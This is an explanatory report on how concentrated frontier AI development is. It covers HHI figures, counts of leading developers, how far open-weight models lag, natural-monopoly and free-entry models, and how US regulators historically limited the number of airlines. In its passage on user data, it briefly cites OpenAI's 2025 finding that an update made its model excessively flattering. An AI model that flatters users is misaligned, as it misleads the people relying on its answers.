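# Regulation, Competition and the Number of Frontier AI Developers

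## What does concentration mean, and how concentrated is frontier AI now?

Frontier AI developers are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. These models are programs whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. The developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model, gradually adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers inside it), then trains it further on problems whose answers a computer can check. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips and a great deal of money, nearly all of it spent before the first customer pays. Answering one more question with the finished model costs little by comparison.

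In late 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable models. A larger group of mostly Chinese developers reaches similar results some months later. Economics might explain why the leading group is so small. Governments might also come to determine its size, since they write safety rules, review mergers, control the sale of advanced chips and buy AI systems. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing roughly how many developers there are now, which depends a good deal on what one counts.

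### Number, shares and control

Concentration is the extent to which a few organisations dominate an activity. It depends on the number of developers, their market shares, and who controls them. A market with ten developers is still concentrated if one of them has 90% of the customers. Four developers of equal size may share a large investor or answer to the same government, and for some decisions they then behave like fewer than four.

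Competition authorities combine number and shares in the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). The formula squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the share of the first firm, s₂ that of the second, and so on for all n firms. A single firm with the whole market scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, works the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent:

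900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. For this market it is 10,000 / 2,600, or about 3.8. Four equal firms would score 2,500, which gives an effective number of four. If one of the four instead had 70 percent of the market and the others had 10 percent each, the index would rise to 5,200 and the effective number would fall to 1.9, making the market about as concentrated as one with two equal firms.

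American agencies treat a market between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Six equal firms score 1,667 and five score 2,000, so a market of equal firms becomes highly concentrated when it shrinks from six firms to five. The U.S. Department of Justice explains in *Guideline 1* of its merger guidelines that when firms with shares a and b combine, the index rises by 2ab. If the two smaller firms in the example merged, it would rise by 2 × 20 × 20 = 800 points, to 3,400. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800.

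The formula does not include ownership or nationality. To assess control, one has to change what counts as a unit, for example by adding together the shares of all the firms in one country and squaring the total.

### The mid-2026 measurements

Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, did this in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for the whole chain of inputs behind AI, from minerals to finished models. Akimitsu scored each step on the same 10,000-point scale, using data as of July 2026. The last column below divides 10,000 by the index.

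| What Akimitsu measured | Largest share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models, by provider (July 2026) | 19%, one firm | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Releases of "frontier" models, by developer (2025) | | about 490 | 20 |
| Releases of "frontier" models, by country (2026, to July) | | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Cloud computing infrastructure (2025) | 63%, three firms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips (2025) | about 57%, one firm | 4,174 | 2.4 |
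| Advanced chip packaging (2025) | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | 100%, ASML | about 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI has focused on the least concentrated part of the supply chain. Models and cloud computing both fall below the 1,800 threshold. Concentration is severe among suppliers such as the Taiwanese company TSMC, which joins processors and memory into finished AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. These companies don't train frontier models, so their dominance does not by itself reduce the number of developers. But it lets a government with authority over one of them affect who gets chips, which is how export controls work.

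The upstream figures are fairly reliable, because hardly anyone disputes that ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The figures for models are much less reliable, and they matter most for counting developers.

The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests on to many providers' models, and covers one day, 20 July 2026. Its users are presumably people who like to compare and switch, and the figure excludes use through chatbot subscriptions or direct purchases from developers. Chinese open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) drew about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter, and it would be surprising if they had two thirds of the world's AI use. Akimitsu describes the usage figure as a proxy and a snapshot. It is also a lower bound, because Akimitsu leaves the small providers that OpenRouter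 groups together out of the sum of squares.

Other measurements give quite different results. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices and competition in language-model services, puts the index at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent and the combined share of the four largest firms fell from about 95 to 81 percent. OpenAI's 34 percent alone contributes 1,156 points, more than Akimitsu's total for the whole market. The 2026 market is highly concentrated under the 1,800-point threshold that the agencies restored in 2023. The study calls it only "moderately concentrated", which fits the 2,500-point threshold they had used since 2010.

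Part of the gap between the two studies probably reflects the difference between usage and revenue. Cheap open-weight models can handle many requests while bringing in little revenue. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, but also said that competition for customers now extended beyond the "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly". It cited Fireworks, which runs open models for its customers and was processing over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March.

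*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses a more unusual measure, which makes the market look even more open. It weights companies by their number of business relationships instead of by sales. Its index for AI models is 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 360 on the usual scale, equivalent to about 28 equal firms. The paper notes that weighting by revenue would probably give a higher figure. The trend is more informative than the level. Concentration rose over time even as the number of companies grew, because activity among the largest grew faster.

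Akimitsu's index of about 490 for developers has a different problem, which is that it counts too many models as "frontier". Its data come from the research group Epoch AI, and the 2025 sample contains 164 frontier models, or about three a week. Most of them cannot have been at or near the highest capability of the time. The index also counts releases, so a company that releases ten middling models weighs ten times as much as one that releases only the best model of the year. The figure does show that many organisations can train large models of some kind.

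The country figure of 5,539 uses the same sample and is the closest Akimitsu comes to measuring control. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, so these two countries account for about 4,040 points of that year's index. The jump to 5,539 in 2026 rests on only the 23 models released by July, and Akimitsu rightly calls it provisional. The figure is consistent with 16 models from one country, six from another and one from a third. If two of the leader's models had come from the runner-up instead, the index would be about 4,930. Two countries would still produce nearly all of these models, but it is much less certain that concentration by country is still rising.

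### Counting firms at the leading edge

Any market with five firms or fewer has an index of at least 2,000. An index of 1,150 therefore cannot describe the small group that builds the best models, and a plain count works better for that group. The U.S. Department of Justice says that in merger cases the agencies may count the significant competitors where shares are hard to measure or where a gap separates the main competitors from smaller rivals, and both conditions hold in frontier AI.

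Counts of frontier AI developers range from three to five. In the law-review essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) count three, "maybe three and a half": OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and perhaps Elon Musk's company xAI. The scholars they argue against, who worry about monopoly, start from a 2025 list of five that adds Meta. Goldstein and Salib accept that the number is small but deny that this shows a lack of competition. The dispute depends on the economics of training.

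Rankings from late 2026 support a count of three frontier developers. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests leading models and combines the results into one score, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on its Intelligence Index. The best model scored 58 and Google's best scored 50, which suggested a frontier of two firms. Three weeks later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60. By then Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had come in second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

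Other tests rank the same three companies differently. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 169 in October on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which pools many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. Anthropic or OpenAI comes first, alone or tied, in all of these rankings. Google was three points behind the leaders on Epoch AI's index in October and five points behind the top score on the Intelligence Index in November.

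Meta and xAI are harder to place. Scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 show why some lists include them, since each has been close to the front within the past year and a half. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 when it appeared in July 2025, level with OpenAI's o3 at 147.3. Meta's Muse Spark reached 155.1 in April 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro stood at 157.7. Artificial Analysis also found in November that only Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had models on the cost frontier, the set of models that no cheaper model matches.

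Three equal firms would score 3,333 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If we count countries instead of firms, the leading edge scores 10,000, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American. Akimitsu's picture of two rival states is accurate for the wider group that can train strong models, but not for the leading edge.

### How far behind the followers are

The companies trailing the leaders mostly publish open-weight models. The main ones in China are Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). In the United States, Amazon joined them on 1 December 2026 with its model Ergo. Many are fast followers that match the best models some months later at much lower cost.

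The gap between open-weight and closed models is usually measured by how much earlier a closed model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this for 3 December 2026 using Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a scale built for comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

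The lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day for each day that no better open model arrived. An average is steadier. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date at which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six when Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher than the closed one. An earlier calculation, for January 2023 to October 2025, had given three months, so the gap had widened slightly if anything. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different method, based on data from the evaluator METR on how long a task a model can complete, and gives a lag of about 4.4 months.

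Open-weight models often lag further behind on particular skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model on cybersecurity tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI security institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

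Most of these figures are probably too low. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on tests whose questions are private. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026 so that 60 percent of it rested on private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and best open model went from 3 points to 12. The new index also contains different tasks, so the private material may not explain the whole change. A joint British and American test of hacking ability in July also suggests a larger gap. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). All these comparisons use models that the public or outside testers can access, and Raschka points out that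 leading laboratories may be holding back stronger ones.

The definition covers organisations "at or near" the highest capability, so the number of frontier developers depends on how much lag counts as near. If "near" means within a few points of the best score, there are three. If it means within six months on public tests, Moonshot and Amazon also qualify and Z.ai and DeepSeek probably do, which makes seven even without Meta and xAI. The narrow count is relevant to questions about who first reaches a dangerous capability, and the wider count to questions about who will have it within the year.

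### When regulation determines concentration

An industry can have both regulation and few firms without the regulation having caused this. Regulation determines concentration only if the number or kind of developers would be different without it. It can make this difference in three ways.

A government can cap the number of developers, for instance by issuing a fixed number of licences. A cap matters only if it is lower than the number of developers that costs would otherwise allow. If costs leave room for three developers, a cap of five has no effect, but a cap of two removes one developer and raises the concentration index from 3,333 to 5,000, assuming the firms are equal in size.

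Regulation can also raise the cost of entry. Safety tests, audits and security measures are largely fixed costs, which do not depend on how much a firm sells. In an invented example, a market yields $14 billion a year towards fixed costs, its firms split this equally, and each has fixed costs of $3 billion a year. Four firms can survive on $3.5 billion each, but a fifth would cut every firm's share to $2.8 billion. If a rule adds $0.3 billion to each firm's costs, all four can stay, but if it adds $1 billion, one has to leave. Whether a given burden drives a firm out therefore depends on how close the weakest firm already is to leaving. Conversely, a government that pays for computing power might make room for a developer that could not otherwise exist.

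Finally, a government can choose who may take part. It may bar foreign companies, deny some of them chips, favour one supplier in its purchases or own a developer outright. The index can stay the same throughout. With equal shares, three private American companies score 3,333, and so do three state laboratories in three different countries, though few people would consider the two situations alike. The kind of developers therefore matters as well as the number.

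No government has capped the number of organisations that may train frontier models, so a cap cannot explain why three are at the front today. Export controls on chips may partly explain which three they are.

The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe the same industry without the rule. The best substitute is to compare the industry before and after a rule, or two countries of which only one adopted it. Finding few firms in a licensed industry is weak evidence that licensing reduced their number, since high fixed costs could have had the same result and may even have been the reason for licensing. Missing a real effect is just as easy. Investors who expect a strict rule may stay away before it exists, so a before-and-after comparison can understate its effect. When an authority blocks a merger, the number of firms doesn't change, so anyone who looks only for changes in the number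 will miss the effect.

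## What would competition alone produce?

To judge whether a rule has changed the number of frontier developers, we need to know roughly how many there would be without it. Most economists who have tried to estimate this begin with costs. A frontier model is expensive to build and cheap to run, and products like that tend to have few suppliers. Whether there are one, three or ten depends mostly on how fast the cost of building rises and how quickly rivals can copy the result.

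### Why the costs favour a small group

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. Economists write the total cost of producing a quantity Q as C(Q). Costs are subadditive if, however two firms divide the output into Q₁ and Q₂,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose training a model costs F and computing each answer costs c, so that Q answers cost C(Q) = F + cQ. Two firms supplying those answers would spend 2F + cQ between them, which is F more than one firm would spend. By this definition, any product with a fixed cost and a constant cost per unit is a natural monopoly, so the size of the saving matters more than whether it exists. Goldstein and Salib put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and the cost of answering its users at around $5 billion. On those figures, two identical companies sharing the same users would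 spend $7 billion where one would spend $6 billion, or about 17 percent more. Customers might well think a choice of supplier is worth the extra cost.

McNish (2026) makes the opposite complaint from a legal perspective, arguing that theorists have defined natural monopoly in a way that fits no real industry. The paper proposes a five-part test for deciding which products to regulate as natural monopolies.

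In September 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of every rival, Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, predicted a tendency to natural monopoly among the most capable models and intense competition among the rest. Their main reason was that fixed costs are high relative to running costs. A single model can also edit prose for one customer and check code for another, so its developer can spread the training cost over much of the economy. They noted that one producer would be best for efficiency alone, since rivals who train models for the same tasks duplicate one another's spending, but that producer would also have substantial power over its customers.

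Scarce inputs make entry harder still. Few people know how to build a frontier model, and they prefer employers with enough computing power for ambitious work, so a newcomer has to pay them a premium to leave a leading company. Goldstein and Salib mention rumours that Meta offered packages of $100 million. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a new developer also depends on a chip market that Nvidia dominates and will probably rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Google trains its own models, and Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open-weight models change much, because anyone who runs one at scale still needs the same chips and clouds.

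They also repeat an argument about user data that Narechania made in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). The developer of the first successful product collects users' questions and reactions before any competitor does. Training on this data improves the product, which attracts more users, who provide more data and extend the developer's lead.

A year after their first paper, Korinek and Vipra (2024) described a very different market in *Concentrating Intelligence*. By September 2024, fourteen companies had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. xAI had reached third place on a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding, and prices barely covered the cost of computing the answers. Korinek and Vipra were not reassured, because many digital platforms had gone through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before a shake-out left one or a few of them dominant. AI already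 showed signs of a shake-out. During 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google made deals with the smaller developers Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, respectively. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and paid for a licence. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying in the race was a major reason for these deals.

### How many firms a market can hold

Subadditivity concerns the cheapest way to supply a market, not how many firms will try to supply it. In the previous section's invented example, firms shared $14 billion a year no matter how many of them there were. In practice, each entrant also pushes prices down, so the total shrinks.

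The simplest model that allows for this has a straight demand line. Customers buy a total quantity Q at a price P = a − bQ, and each unit costs c to produce. Each firm decides how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, and earns (P − c) on every unit. If all n firms are alike, each does best by producing

q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1))

The margin on each unit is then P − c = (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives what each firm earns before it pays its fixed cost:

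S/(n + 1)², where S = (a − c)²/b

S measures the size of the market and is four times what a monopolist would earn before paying the fixed cost F. Firms enter until one more would push each firm's earnings before that cost, S/(n + 1)², below F. For example, if S is $100 billion a year and F is $3 billion, four firms enter.

| Number of firms | Each earns before fixed cost | Each earns after fixed cost |
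|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.8 | −0.2 |

This market is a natural monopoly by the definition above, but it has four firms. Together they spend 12 on fixed costs, while one firm would spend 3. A firm enters if it can cover its own costs, whether or not customers need another supplier.

In general, n is the largest whole number no greater than √(S/F) − 1. Because of the square root, the number of firms responds slowly to costs. Doubling F from 3 to 6 removes only one firm, and F must quadruple to 12 to leave a monopoly.

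The result also depends on how firms compete. In this model, each firm commits to a quantity, much as a developer commits to an amount of computing power, and the price stays above c. If identical firms instead undercut one another until the price equals c, two firms can't recover their fixed costs and only one will stay. Fierce price competition, of the kind Korinek and Vipra saw in 2024, can therefore lead to fewer firms. Differences between products can allow more firms to stay. Goldstein and Salib observe that some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, or use one for code and the other for mathematics, and will pay for both. Each company then keeps some customers even when a rival is cheaper.

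### When the cost of competing grows with the market

If F stays at 3 while the market grows fourfold, to S = 400, the model gives ten firms instead of four. AI revenue has been growing very fast, but this need not bring more frontier developers, because F can rise too. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains how. In some industries a firm can win customers by spending more in advance on quality or advertising. A larger market makes that spending more profitable, and rivals have to match it, so F rises with S. Sutton compared food and drink industries in six countries. Where firms hardly advertised, as with salt and sugar, large markets could be quite fragmented. Where they advertised heavily, a few firms kept large shares even in the biggest countries.

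The effect appears in the model if each firm must spend a fixed 1 plus 2 percent of S to keep up with its rivals. At S = 100 this is 3, as before.

| Market size S | Firms if F stays at 3 | Firms if F = 1 + 2% of S |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 400 | 10 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 56 | 6 |

The last column never exceeds six, however large the market becomes. The 2 percent figure is invented, and Sutton's models derive the spending from the firms' choices instead of assuming it.

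Frontier AI looks like an industry of this kind. Scaling laws link a model's performance to the computing power used to train it, so developers know roughly how much extra spending will improve a model. Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate that spending on computing power for leading models had tripled every year, and concluded that the number of firms a market of given size could support was "shrinking fast". But the market was also growing, and they could not tell whether it or spending would grow faster.

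Since then costs and revenue have risen more or less together. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4-fold a year since it passed $1 billion, and Anthropic's tenfold, slowing to sevenfold after July 2025. If S and F grow by the same factor, the number of firms in the model does not change, and this is roughly the case for OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its costs, which may mean that the market has room for another firm or just that Anthropic took customers from OpenAI. The spending totals include the cost of serving customers as well as research and training, so they are only a rough guide to F.

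Money does not guarantee a developer a leading model. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably had the most computing power of the five frontier developers in late 2025, with Anthropic well behind OpenAI and xAI probably fifth. Less than a year later, Anthropic's best model tied with OpenAI's on Epoch AI's capability index, and Meta, the remaining developer of the five, was not in the top three.

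An entrant also doesn't have to build everything itself. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front. If the tenant fails, the owner can rent the data center to someone else. The cost of a training run, however, is sunk, since nobody will buy a second-rate model for what it cost to make. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI computing power is probably used outside the frontier labs. In principle, a well-funded newcomer could bid for some of it.

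### Do followers undo the advantage?

Goldstein and Salib's first reason for rejecting the natural monopoly argument is fast following. They write that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but training one just as good six months later is cheap. They expect this to continue as long as training methods keep improving and performance rises slowly with computing power.

The first regularity gives less support than Goldstein and Salib suggest. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model would still cost a follower about $600 million after six months, and $125 million after two years. Their main example is V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which cost just over $5 million to train and far outperformed GPT-4, which had cost over $100 million. They say V3 came a year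 after GPT-4, but the gap was closer to 21 months. Halving every eight months would bring $100 million down to about $16 million in that time, so DeepSeek did considerably better than the estimate predicts. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's recipe for about the same sum.

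On the second regularity, Goldstein and Salib say that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. If performance rose with the tenth root of computing power, doubling it would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would then reach 79 percent of the leader's performance. That may be enough for drafting an email, but small differences add up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a hundred steps without a mistake 37 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time.

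Distillation probably explains some of what general progress does not. A follower sends a large number of questions to a leading model and trains its own model on the answers. Vipra and Korinek mention Alpaca, an early open model trained this way on a closed model's answers. At the price OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in September 2024, $1 per 100,000 tokens, a million worked answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000. The long chains of reasoning that current models produce cost more, but even a bill a thousand times larger would be small beside what the leaders spend on training. The follower thus gets part of the benefit of the leader's fixed spending and pays for it by the token.

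A follower that distills a leader's model can copy only what the leader sells, and the leader can hide its model's reasoning or refuse customers who buy suspiciously many answers. Distillation can bring a company close to the frontier, but it is a poor way to move beyond it. Followers rarely disclose how much they rely on distillation, so outsiders can only guess how much of their progress it explains.

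Overall, the 2026 evidence supports Goldstein and Salib on how quickly competitors follow, since the best open-weight models trail by only about four months on public tests. It also supports them on prices, as OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for the better GPT-5, released in August 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, and others as low as 3-fold on one mathematics test.

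Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies, most of them fast followers, earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Yet Chinese open-weight models handled about two thirds of the traffic on OpenRouter in July. Some of the revenue gap comes from giving models away, and some probably comes from chip shortages and buyers' distrust of Chinese suppliers. Still, the gap suggests that many customers pay much more for the newest abilities.

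Fast following can reduce the number of developers at the frontier. In the free-entry model, suppose frontier models could earn S = 100 in a year if no follower matched them. If followers match them after six months, and the extra earnings then vanish, S falls to 50 and the market supports three firms instead of four. If followers need only four months, S is 33 and the market supports two. So cheap imitation can protect customers from high prices while reducing the number of companies that can afford to lead. Goldstein and Salib are mostly concerned with prices, and their argument about prices is stronger than the case against it, but the same facts may weaken their position on the number of frontier developers. Following is also good training for leading, which helps their case. A company that has learned to build strong models cheaply could later decide to spend what a leader spends, as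 xAI did almost from the start.

### Does user data still protect a leader?

Goldstein and Salib next argue that user data has lost its importance. Developers once improved models mainly by feeding them more text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems many times and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress then depends on engineers who can build good virtual environments and problems with checkable answers. Goldstein and Salib add that training on users' preferences brings diminishing returns and can do harm, citing OpenAI's 2025 finding that an update had made its model excessively flattering.

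Korinek and Vipra, who worry about concentration, agree with part of this. They do not regard user data as the main source of improvement, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that data can help the laggard more than the leader if the value of extra data declines fast enough. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) goes further and calls the worries of competition authorities "unjustified and overstated".

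*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) comes to the opposite conclusion. Its model uses the ratio between how strongly use of a product improves the next version and how quickly the resulting data loses its value. Several firms can survive below a critical threshold, but above it the industry tips towards one. On this account, the ratio was low while developers trained on public text, but human feedback and synthetic data (data that models produce) have raised it past the threshold, so the changes that Goldstein and Salib welcome would favour monopoly.

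The mathematics of tipping is plausible, but tipping depends on the ratio being high, and the record of the past three years suggests that it isn't. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in early 2026, far more than its rivals, yet OpenAI lost market share and Anthropic's revenue grew about three times as fast. DeepSeek and Moonshot stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer users than OpenAI. This could change as models take on longer work. Goldstein and Salib themselves imagine a model that learns an electrician's trade by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands. A company with many such customers would have data that engineers can't easily simulate.

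Vipra and Korinek point out that producing synthetic data and simulated environments takes computing power. A newcomer that uses these in place of data from a billion users therefore needs more chips, which partly offsets the advantage of needing less user data.

### Does some market power pay for itself?

Goldstein and Salib's last argument accepts that leading developers may have some market power and defends it. Companies invest in new models because they hope to charge more than the running cost for a while. Goldstein and Salib draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for the idea of a "sweet spot" in which firms face enough competition to keep improving and still earn enough to pay for it. They cite Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model, in which more market power simply brings more research, but the sweet spot comes from a 2005 paper that the two wrote with three other economists.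 Goldstein and Salib suggest that roughly four leaders, with followers close behind, may be near the best arrangement.

In the free-entry model with S = 100 and F = 3, customers' gains plus firms' profits total 34.5 for one firm, 38.4 for two, 37.9 for three and 36 for four. The total is highest with two firms because the benefit of lower prices from a third or fourth firm is smaller than the fixed cost it duplicates. The calculation leaves out innovation, however. If experts disagree about how to improve AI, as Goldstein and Salib stress, several companies trying different approaches may find improvements that one or two would miss, making some of the duplicated spending worthwhile.

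The evidence for market power at the frontier has become stronger since 2024, when prices barely covered running costs. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing power and infrastructure, according to the investment-research company Sacra. That spending covers more than serving customers, so revenue must exceed the computing cost of serving them by a wider margin. The ratio was down from 2.08 in the previous quarter, a fall Anthropic blamed mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power. The company still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over nine months. Its prices seem to cover most of its investment, but not yet all of it.

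This is hard to reconcile with a scenario that Goldstein and Salib sketch for 2045, in which four companies each take in $10 trillion a year, charge little more than the cost of energy and computing, and keep a profit of about 1 percent, or $100 billion. The argument that market power pays for innovation would not apply to companies with so little of it. If the $100 billion also has to pay for training the next model, it may not be enough. Anthropic's total computing bill is already close to $40 billion a year and has been quadrupling. Either profits will stay well above 1 percent, or spending will slow down, or some of the four will drop out.

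### If AI does the research

All of this assumes that people do the research. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with better internal models can write code and run experiments faster than its competitors. It then builds its next model sooner, which speeds up its research again. If further progress doesn't become too difficult too quickly, the leader could pull steadily away. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help, which the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

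Faster progress need not lengthen the delay between competitors, though. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one four months behind the other, and each one's speed depends only on how good its own models are. The follower will reach every point on the path four months after the leader, however fast progress becomes. But as progress speeds up, those four months amount to a larger gap in ability. If ability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(4/12), or about 1.26. If it doubles every month, the factor is 2⁴ = 16. Competitors could therefore stay equally close in time while growing far apart in ability, which is what counts for a company trying to win customers or a government trying to defend its networks.

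The delay would grow if the leader also had another advantage, most likely in computing power, because automated researchers run on chips. According to one of Epoch AI's estimates, memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million copies of a frontier model working at once, and a company with 5 percent of it could run at least 1.6 million. Chips would matter more and scarce talent less. Research spending, which is a fixed cost, could then rise with the supply of chips instead of the supply of experts, and Sutton's ceiling on the number of firms might fall. Followers can shorten the delay by distilling the leader's models and using them for research. If the leader sells its best system as soon as it is ready, its rivals' engineers get the same help as its own.

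Progress sped up in 2026. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the leading scores rose by about 10 points in the nine months to April and by about 11 in the following six. This comparison uses only three readings, and Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates the index. AI-assisted research and growth in spending may both have contributed, but we can't separate their effects using these scores. Models evidently do not replace researchers yet. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that led its index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

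There is little sign so far that leads compound. Open-weight models have fallen only slightly further behind, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google remain close together. If leads compounded, the same company would be in front each time by a growing margin. But if a developer reserved its best model for its own researchers, rivals could not distil it or use it in their research, and the real lag would grow while public rankings still showed one of a few months.

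## When have governments themselves set the number of firms in an industry?

American regulators and lawmakers have several times set rules for how many companies an industry could have, or how large one of them could grow. Airlines, cellular telephony, radio and credit rating all operated under such a rule and later without it. Drug approval sets no such limit but affects the number of firms through cost. Defence and nuclear weapons differ because the government was also the customer or the owner.

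### Airlines: sixteen carriers and no newcomers

In 1938 Congress put the airlines under a federal regulator, which soon became the Civil Aeronautics Board. An airline needed a certificate from the board to carry passengers between states, and the certificate listed its routes. The board also controlled fares, mergers and whether an airline could stop serving a city. FindLaw (1998) counts 16 trunk airlines at the start, meaning the carriers that flew scheduled national and international services. They received certificates for the routes they already flew. Over the next four decades the board refused nearly a hundred petitions for new service and admitted no new trunk carriers.

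It did this without a formal ban. An enthusiasts' history, Yesterday's Airlines' *The Regulated Era 1938-1978*, explains that each application was for a particular route and that the applicant had to show a proven ability to serve it. A company that had never flown could hardly show that.

The number of trunk airlines had fallen from 16 to ten by 1978, because trunks merged and, with entry closed, no new ones replaced them. The regulator could refuse a merger, and United Air Lines and Western Air Express failed to get permission for theirs (Civil Aeronautics Authority, 1940). But it approved enough others to shrink the industry.

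Costs would have allowed more airlines than the board permitted. The board had authority only over flights between states, so Pacific Southwest Airlines could fly within California without its permission, as could Southwest Airlines within Texas from 1971. Both charged about half as much as the trunk airlines did on interstate routes of similar length.

The board became a standard example of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules or the regulator to their own advantage. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it mainly benefits them. His examples included the board's refusal to admit new trunk lines. In the free-entry model, such protection raises each firm's profit. With S = 100 and F = 3, four firms earn 1 each after fixed costs, but if a regulator admits only two, each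 earns 8.1. In 1971 the board went further and let American, TWA and United agree to cut flights on routes they shared.

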